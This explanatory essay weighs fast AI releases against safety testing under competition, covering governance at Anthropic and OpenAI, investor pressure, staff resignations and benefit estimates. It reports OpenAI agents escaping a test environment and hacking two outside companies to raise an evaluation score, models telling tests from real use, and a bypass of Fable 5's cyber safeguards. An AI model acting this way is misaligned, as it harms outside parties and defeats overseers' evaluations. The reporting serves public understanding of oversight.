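# Deploying AI quickly for public benefit when developers compete

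## Why can releasing AI quickly both serve and harm the public?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide several times a year when to release a new one. Releasing a model early lets people benefit from it sooner, but leaves less time to learn how it could be misused or what it might do wrong on its own. Competition adds pressure to release early, because a company that waits may lose customers to a faster rival.

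Suppose a company has a new model that helps nurses write up patient notes and programmers find bugs in code. The model works, but one safety test, which checks whether it would help an intruder break into computer networks, needs two more months. A rival will launch a similar model next week.

AI developers claim that useful systems should reach people without delay. They also assert the public-interest principle, which holds that a developer's own interests rank below the public's when the two conflict. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, makes both claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also writes that Anthropic has "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit."

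A developer's interest in releasing quickly conflicts with the public's only when speed is worth more to the developer than to its users, which happens less often than it seems. Suppose testing a model would delay its release by two months. If two months of help for nurses and programmers outweighs the harm the test might catch, releasing now is good for both the public and the company. If the likely harm is greater, waiting helps people more, and a company that wants to help people has no reason to hurry.

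Once the rival launches next week, nurses and programmers will have a similar tool whatever the company does, so if the company waits, they lose only the difference between the two products. The company now has more to lose by waiting, because customers who sign with the rival may not come back. The rival's announcement therefore weakens a manager's argument that "our users need this now", even though it gives the manager a stronger motive to make it.

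An early release could benefit people if the rival's model is worse, more expensive, or more dangerous. But finishing the test could also protect those who don't use the model, such as a hospital whose network an intruder breaks into with its help.

### From training to general release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The group is small partly because developing a leading system from scratch is expensive. It costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

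The developer first trains the model by running a very large body of text, images and code through it, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. Further rounds of training then make the model better at particular kinds of work, such as reasoning through a problem in steps.

For example, Anthropic's staff tested snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview during training, according to the model's system card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests). Some of those snapshots had no safeguards, the measures that make a model less likely to cause harm or be misused. Outside groups, including government organizations, tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Early signs of unusual ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use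 a model widely. Internal use began on February 24, 2026.

Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure of these abilities to April 7. Anthropic chose a limited release, which gives a model only to selected users, and let a small number of partners use it for cyber defense. A general release, open to anyone who signs up or pays, followed on June 9 with a newer model of the same class. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, passes queries on some risky topics to an older model, while Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. All of these steps count as deployment, including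 the internal one.

A developer in a hurry can save time at almost any of these points, including outside testing. Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which rules out large experiments. Developers grant this access voluntarily, so testers can't easily complain. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organization METR.

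Other ways of saving time inconvenience users. To get Fable 5 out "both safely and quickly," Anthropic set the model's safeguards to err on the side of blocking, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A nurse with an innocent question about a toxin might get a weaker model's answer, which is annoying, but the developer has saved time without exposing third parties to more danger.

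The last weeks of testing are sometimes worth a good deal. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and of trusting its methods for monitoring the model's reasoning too much. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test results before release do not reliably predict real-world risk, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. In the nurses' case, two more months of testing would provide better evidence about the model and a decent chance of catching a serious fault, but no guarantee.

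### Three things people call speed

People use the word "speed" for three different things: how soon a developer releases a finished model, how fast research produces the next one, and how quickly a hospital adopts a tool that already exists.

At Anthropic, at least, most spending on computing goes toward increasing capabilities. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Capabilities are growing quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of projects meant to represent real remote work, the best model in October 2025 completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard, and Fable 5 has since completed 16.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN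 #76*.

Release is the step in the opening case, where the model exists and only the date is open.

Adoption is slower and more uneven than release. A programmer can switch to a new model the afternoon it comes out. A hospital has to choose a product, check it against its own records and rules, and train its staff. If that takes a year, a two-month delay in release may matter little to the nurses. The same delay can therefore affect some users much more than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes adoption as uneven across countries and regions, though faster in some places than that of many earlier technologies.

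Developing AI quickly and releasing it quickly carry different dangers. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. A later release date would not have prevented this, since the break-in happened during testing. Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, as concluding that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

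A developer could therefore slow the growth of capabilities and still work hard to get existing models into clinics and schools. Amodei calls for such a slowdown in his September 2026 essay, but says explicitly that he does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Today's models can already help with patient notes, but the cures he hopes for probably depend on better models, so a slower pace would probably delay them.

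### Where competitive pressure comes from

Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, money, staff or influence that a developer expects if a rival moves first. AI developers already compete in a very large market. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people used general-purpose AI by the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about fourteen times its revenue in the same period of 2025.

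That revenue can fall quickly. About 80% of it came from business customers who pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice. They can also switch to competitors. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. It also quotes a technology executive who calls the risk of firms switching to cheaper models "existential." By the third quarter, Anthropic's growth had slowed to a little under 50% over the previous three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

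Computing contracts make a loss of customers much harder to absorb. Anthropic has promised cloud companies at least $475 billion in future purchases, and Kahn puts the total at up to $750 billion once deals to lease chips are included. Anthropic owes much of this even if its customers use little computing. At the third quarter's rate of sales, the cloud purchases alone equal about seven years of revenue. The company told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A missed launch could therefore make those commitments harder to meet, as well as reduce that quarter's sales.

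Investors push in the same direction. In May 2026 they put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars, compared with OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Investors would not pay such prices for a company they expected to fall behind. They also react when researchers change companies. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell after well-known researchers announced that they were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions "ever-growing pay packages" for leading talent.

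American developers and officials also fear that slowing down unilaterally would give the lead to Chinese companies, whose open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) are closing the gap, Axios reported. When a company loses customers to another American company, the public may be no worse off. Many more people could be harmed if the lead passes to a government that would use AI to control its population. Competition with China can therefore be a public-interest reason to release AI quickly, although developers that need revenue have a strong incentive to cite it.

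People inside the companies describe the pressure similarly. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter saying that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz quotes the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is dated September 1, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9. That is a new version every ten to twelve weeks, so a two-month wait uses up most of the time before the next version is due.

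Users gain from some of this competition. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the words and parts of words a model reads), and version 5.2 costs $8. Customers can also reward restraint. After Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But the government still had a supplier, because within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

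### What a release decision has to weigh

The benefit of releasing a model now is the extra help it would give people beyond what they already have or will soon get from someone else. Economists would call this the marginal benefit, and it can be far smaller than the total good the model does. It is also what people lose by waiting, and a developer can try to estimate it.

Harm is harder to count, and the developer will not bear all of it. In its prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A company choosing a launch date therefore bears the full loss when a customer leaves, but only part of the loss from a disaster. In *Prioritization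 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when the firms privately thought outsized harms were probable.

Decisions about how quickly to release a model should give a lot of weight to whether a mistake can be undone. Three days after the general release of Fable 5, the US government barred non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, and restored it on July 1 after working with the government on a system to block such attempts, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and said the model gave attackers no more help than other public models did. A developer that runs a model on its own computers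 can withdraw it in days, though its users then lose access, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Withdrawal also doesn't repair a break-in that has already happened. Waiting can do permanent harm too, because some patients may die before a treatment arrives.

The remaining question is who makes the judgment. After Anthropic's share sale, its founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to elect most of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Governments have also begun to influence releases. The Center for AI Safety reported that in June 2026 OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to stagger the release, and that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.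 State lawmakers who sponsored three laws on frontier AI argued in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the race between developers makes protecting the public more urgent. The nurses in the opening case can choose which model to use once it is out, but the hospital that an intruder might attack with its help has no say in the release. Unless a government or an outside evaluator represents the hospital's interests, the company decides how much weight to give its safety while also trying to meet a launch date.

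## What does it mean to rank a developer's interests below the public's?

If the company with the unfinished test agrees that the public's interests rank above its own, it still has to decide how far above. People who endorse this principle mean at least three different things by it.

On the strictest reading, the public's interest always comes first. If delaying a release would leave the public even slightly better off, the developer delays it, whatever the loss to itself. On another reading, the principle sets limits within which the developer may pursue profit like any other firm. The developer might refuse, for example, to release any model that gives an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. On the weakest reading, the public's interest counts for more than the developer's, but a big enough loss to the developer can still outweigh it.

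### Testing the readings

A developer's interests can conflict with the public's. Suppose a two-month test before release has a 1% chance of catching a flaw that would cost hospitals and other outsiders $10 billion. Skipping the test would then cost the public $100 million on average. Users would lose $40 million worth of help by waiting, so the public is $60 million better off if the company finishes the test. But the company would lose $500 million in sales.

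The company waits under the strict reading, but under the weighted reading it waits only if it values a dollar of public benefit at more than about eight dollars of its own. If the principle only sets limits, the answer depends on whether the company's limits rule out a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage.

If the company charged only what the model costs to run, the nurses' hospital would gain. The strict reading requires the company to charge that price unless it would use the profit in a way that helps people more. Under the other two readings, it may charge more, which is how most people already think about firms that sell something useful.

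The hardest case is a careful developer that would go bankrupt if it delayed release. Suppose early test results look bad and the test will now take eight months. Customers leave for a rival that tests less, and the careful company can't pay for the computing it has ordered. If the suspected flaw crosses one of the company's limits, it can't release and has to close. A limit with an exception for survival would bind only the firms that could survive following it. On the weighted reading, the company might still release, since bankruptcy is about the largest loss it can weigh against the public's interests.

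The strict reading may be the most forgiving, even though it gives the shareholders' losses no weight. The public might also be worse off without the company, because the careless rival would have the market to itself. Suppose managers put the expected harm from releasing at $1 billion. Under the strict reading, they should release if they think losing the company would cost the public $2 billion, but let the company die if they think it would cost $500 million. They have no good way to measure that loss, and their jobs depend on the estimate.

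Limits therefore seem the best of the three for severe, irreversible harm. An outsider can check whether a company exceeded a limit without seeing its accounts or trusting its forecasts. But most releases fall well within any sensible limit, and for those a developer still has to weigh its own interests against the public's. A company that says it puts the public first should be able to say roughly how much weight it gives each.

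### Professional codes

Engineers adopted something close to limits long ago. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." An engineer can take a fee and work for a firm that badly wants a contract, but can't approve a bridge that looks unsafe. If a manager overrules the engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

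The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, calls the public good "always the primary consideration" in its 2018 code of ethics. Under the code, if people can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. By that standard, a developer could release a frontier model only if it kept testing the model afterwards.

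An older code for software engineers, which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, combines limits on what engineers should do with guidance on weighing interests. Under the code, engineers should approve software only if they have good grounds to believe that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. They should also "moderate" the interests of their employer, their client and the users with the public good.

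These codes bind individuals, often weakly. A state licensing board can stop a civil engineer from practicing, and the ACM can expel a member, but nobody needs a license or ACM membership to train an AI model. An engineer signs the plans for a bridge, whereas hundreds of people work on a frontier model and executives decide whether to release it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit "not organized for the private gain of any person," according to its founding certificate, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter, which states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a duty to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee does for a child who will inherit money, so the Charter, taken literally, matches the strict reading of ranking a developer's interests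 below the public's.

The Charter also contains a promise that would require OpenAI to give up its business. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI said it made the promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety.

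Few companies have promised to stop competing with a rival and help it, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, so it could keep competing without openly breaking its word. It also left the details to "case-by-case agreements" with projects that were competing with it for customers.

The Charter is still online, but OpenAI's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), has neither the duty to humanity nor the promise to stop and assist. Instead, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further." He also makes it a goal to put general AI into the hands of as many people as possible. That aim is respectable and could do a lot of good, but it makes it harder to apply the principle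 that the public's interests come first, because a company that counts wide access as the public interest will rarely see a conflict between the public's interest and its own.

In 2024, OpenAI also cut its formal mission statement from several sentences to one that doesn't mention safety, according to Willison's (2026) year-by-year comparison in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the loss of the word "safely" with the move to a for-profit structure. The change suggests that OpenAI wants to make fewer promises that others could hold it to. It doesn't show that OpenAI tests its models less, and Altman still commits the company to err on the side of caution when it is uncertain.

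Anthropic has promised less from the start. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity," and it talks about balancing this purpose against its stockholders' interests. That position is closest to the weighted reading. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that the two do not conflict in most daily decisions. It created special arrangements for the exceptions, so that its leaders would check future models for catastrophic risks "rather than prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives."

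### Who can enforce the principle

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists three things its directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose itself. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, does not tell directors how much weight to give each. A board that considered the hospital's safety but gave it very little weight would probably be within the law, as long as the directors were well informed, had no personal conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

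The hospital can't sue over the balance either. As Anthropic acknowledges, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and the public benefit form does not change that. After a break-in, the hospital might sue for negligence, like any other victim.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed which stockholders can sue. Under Delaware law, stockholders who think the board has struck the wrong balance can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of Anthropic. Two percent is therefore about 340 million shares, which would cost about $28 billion at the offering price of $83. The $2 million threshold takes only about 24,000 shares, which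 a charity or a group of worried employees could afford. A hedge fund that considered the company too cautious could also afford them, and would have the same right to sue.

Anthropic thought its legal form was too weak and set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to strengthen it. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and a special share lets them choose four of its seven directors. But they cannot directly forbid a launch. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy.

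The trust gets advance notice of certain large steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post based on a close reading of the company's certificate, loops (2026) suggests that the trustees could block decisions only through the directors they chose.

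For part of 2026 they could not count on a majority even there. One of the trust's directors resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not filled the seat. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If the six split evenly, the chief executive could normally break the tie.

Shareholders may also be able to take the trust's powers away. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let very large majorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz reads the new share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. In early October the trust agreement was still unpublished, so outsiders could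 not check the exact terms.

The trust has used its power to appoint directors, most recently the chief executive of the drug company Novartis in April 2026. There is no public record of it stopping a release. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership supports that description. The first five trustees included the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems under human control. But the four who served in October 2026 were the heads of a global health organization and a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be very good at recognizing when a board is fooling itself, but it is less clear that they could recognize an inadequate safety test.

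Because OpenAI began as a charity, state attorneys general can police what happens to its assets. When it planned to restructure, critics, including former employees, used Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* to ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. The two officials let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025, on several conditions.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. For these decisions, OpenAI has accepted the strict reading of the public-interest principle, which is more than Delaware law requires of Anthropic. A safety committee of the foundation can order protective measures and halt a release. The company must also notify the attorneys general before making significant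 changes to its governance, and they could go to court if it broke the terms.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays until the company had added safeguards. He would not say whether it had halted any releases, because its proceedings are confidential. The foundation is also less independent of the company than it sounds. When the restructuring closed, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

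Such a body has openly used its full power against a chief executive only once, and it lost. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company would have been worth very little without its staff. The dispute wasn't about a particular launch, so it is weak evidence of whether a safety veto would succeed. Still, any trustee or director considering blocking a release now has to expect the same reaction.

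### Pressure from investors

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Shares that sold for $83 opened at $111.50, and at the day's high the company was worth more than $2 trillion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public benefit duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. One day of trading can't settle whether it will, but the buyers do not seem to have expected the duty to cost them much.

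The new shareholders cannot vote the managers out. The founders' special share keeps their narrow voting majority however many shares the company sells, and ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, according to the prospectus. Lichtenberg adds that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. In principle, their control frees the founders to accept lower profits for safety, which few executives of listed companies can do.

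They face the financial pressure in other ways too, starting with computing contracts. In November 2026, Fortune reported that, according to a newer filing, Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If revenue falls short, Anthropic will have to ask investors for more money, and its share price will determine how much it gets.

The share price also matters to the people who make release decisions. Dina (2026) reported in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake.

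Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the same price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund could pay for a great deal of useful work, but like other shareholders, it gains when the share price rises. It gives the public a share of the profits from a release but no say in when the release happens.

A company's description of itself to investors deserves close reading because the company can be sued for misleading them. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) found that Anthropic's IPO filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its promise to put humanity's benefit first. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little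 about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus addressed to the public.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that develop better versions of themselves. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws with speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement." The two positions are consistent if the limits apply to every rival at once. Until they do, investors have good reason to expect Anthropic to keep pursuing recursive self-improvement.

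OpenAI has taken the other course for now. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. That spares it scrutiny from public shareholders for a while. But it still has investors and computing bills, and companies put off listings for many reasons, so the decision is only modest evidence that safety came first. Holding back a finished model even though the delay hurt its business would be better evidence.

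### Staff as a check

Employees see test results and launch dates that trustees and attorneys general may never see. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month. He also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving, according to another newsletter, The State of AI. If he is right, the problem is competitive pressure rather than bad faith, and hiring more conscientious people would not solve it.

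Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. After the resignation, Amodei, Altman and other industry leaders said that AI development needed to slow down, and Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The resignation may have contributed to this, though pressure had been building since the summer.

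David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, since the evidence is inside the company.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, drew a general conclusion in the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is that a respected safety researcher lends a company credibility and helps it recruit, whether or not it follows the researcher's advice. The case for staying is that someone who has left can't object to the next launch. If everyone who worries about safety leaves, the people who remain will object less.

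Amodei's account of hiring gives Bengio some support. He describes a "race to the top," in which companies raise their safety standards because job candidates, and sometimes customers or the media, favor those that do. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If that works for job offers, it should also work for resignations, provided the people who leave say publicly what would bring them back. A single resignation probably has much less effect, since the OpenAI staff who won in 2023 did so by threatening to leave together.

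Companies can also give employees financial reasons not to leave and criticize them. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic used concealed clauses in severance agreements to bar people from criticizing it, and that it backed off only after the public had criticized OpenAI for a similar practice. Owning shares in a successful company is another reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's employees also hold a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right that employees and founders can overrule the trust, then people who may have much of their wealth in Anthropic stock will help decide whether the trust, the one body with no wealth in that stock, keeps its power.

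### The need to stay in business

Developers raise the serious objection that a company can't protect anyone if it goes broke or falls far behind. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. Anthropic argues that good safety research requires frontier models, that commercial success helps pay for them, and that rivals copy only a company that matters. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out its rules for handling catastrophic risks, adds that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

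There is some evidence that a leading company can raise its competitors' standards. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News. OpenAI would probably have paid less attention to a small firm. But Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field.

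The argument also tends to add competitors. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, quoted in the open letter about OpenAI's restructuring, Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. OpenAI was the result, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, which they meant to run more carefully. Each new company may well have improved the industry's safety practices, but each also gave the others another rival to keep up with.

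An outsider could partly judge whether the need for commercial strength is a reason or an excuse by comparing what a delay would cost a developer with how much money it has. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing. At its third-quarter rate of sales, losing every customer for two months would cost about $11 billion, and delaying one model would cost far less. A long slump could still be fatal to a company with such large commitments. But a company with that much money can't plausibly claim that a two-month test would end its ability to do good, though a start-up with three months of cash might truthfully say so.

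The timing of the company's argument also matters. A developer can publish in advance how much revenue its safety work needs and which risks would stop a launch regardless of the revenue at stake. Outsiders can then compare its decisions with what it said. They can't do this if the developer first mentions the need for revenue in the week that a rival launches.

If a developer argues that it needs revenue to do safety research, its spending on that research should also rise with its revenue. For Anthropic, an outsider would want to know how much of its research spending goes to making models safer and how much to making them more capable.

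The best evidence would come from decisions that hurt the company's own interests. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Its refusal of the Defense Department's terms and the limited release of Mythos Preview are good candidates, since it gave up sales in both cases. Both are still a little ambiguous, because the refusal brought a surge of app downloads and the limited release spared the company blame for any break-ins a general release might have enabled.

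A forecast made before the decision would be stronger evidence if it showed that the company expected to lose money by waiting. If someone who owned no shares could confirm that the company waited anyway, its claim to put the public first would be hard to doubt. Outsiders could also count how often a developer cites its commercial strength and then decides to launch. If it has done so before twenty launches and gone ahead every time, the argument is probably an excuse.

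## What do people lose when a helpful AI system is delayed?

A developer that cites its users as the reason for launching now is claiming that people would miss out on the system's benefits during a delay. Anyone can roughly estimate those lost benefits and compare them with the harm that more testing would prevent.

Let B be what the model is worth to the public each month, and m the number of months of delay. Waiting then costs m × B. Let H be the harm if the model fails seriously, p0 the chance of such a failure if the developer releases it now, and p1 the chance if the developer tests it further. The public gains from waiting when

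(p0 − p1) × H > m × B

Suppose a model is worth $100 million a month and extra testing would take two months. If the company releases it now, there is a 3% chance of a failure that would cost $20 billion. Testing would lower that chance to 1%. Waiting would save $400 million on average (2% of $20 billion) and cost $200 million, so the company should wait. If the worst plausible failure would cost less than $10 billion, people would be better off with the model now, because waiting would save less than $200 million on average.

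The gap between p0 and p1 depends on what the developer does with the test results. Testing reduces risk only if the developer fixes the faults it finds or cancels the launch. If the developer would release the same model whatever the tests found, p1 equals p0 and users have waited two months without becoming any safer.

Amodei applies this reasoning to slowing AI development as a whole. He thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, and researchers would have learned little from studying them. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight." In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) makes the point mathematically, defining the "value of a month" as how much one more month of delay reduces the danger of a catastrophe.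 In his model, safety research makes every later stage of development less dangerous, but a slower developer also spends longer at each stage with a risky system running. If researchers learn nothing about safety in the meantime, delay increases the danger and the value of a month is negative.

### How a rival's product changes the sum

The $100 million monthly loss applies only if users have no alternative. If they have a rival's product worth 70% as much to them, a delay costs them only the other 30%, or $30 million a month. A two-month delay then costs $60 million, and waiting is worthwhile if the possible harm exceeds $3 billion, rather than $10 billion. Competition therefore weakens the public case for releasing any one system early.

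A rival's product can also reduce the harm that waiting prevents. If intruders could do 70% of the damage with the rival's model, holding this one back prevents only the other 30%, and the tipping point goes back up to $10 billion. A manager who argues that attackers already have a comparable tool should therefore accept that nurses have one too, which reduces the benefit lost by waiting.

The 70% is an average, and the differences between users are large. A programmer who pays for several AI models may hardly notice a delay, while someone whose clinic has no doctor may have no substitute for the delayed system.

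### Measured benefits in medicine and driving

Some of the best evidence of how much AI can help patients comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and Lund University notes that these specialists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading or reading with AI, which scored each woman's images for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk cases and two read the highest-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the AI. The radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez's (2026) review of the trial in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

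Some of those extra cancers might never have made anyone ill, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's main aim, which was to show that screening with AI was not more than 20% worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms, but nobody has yet measured whether it saves lives.

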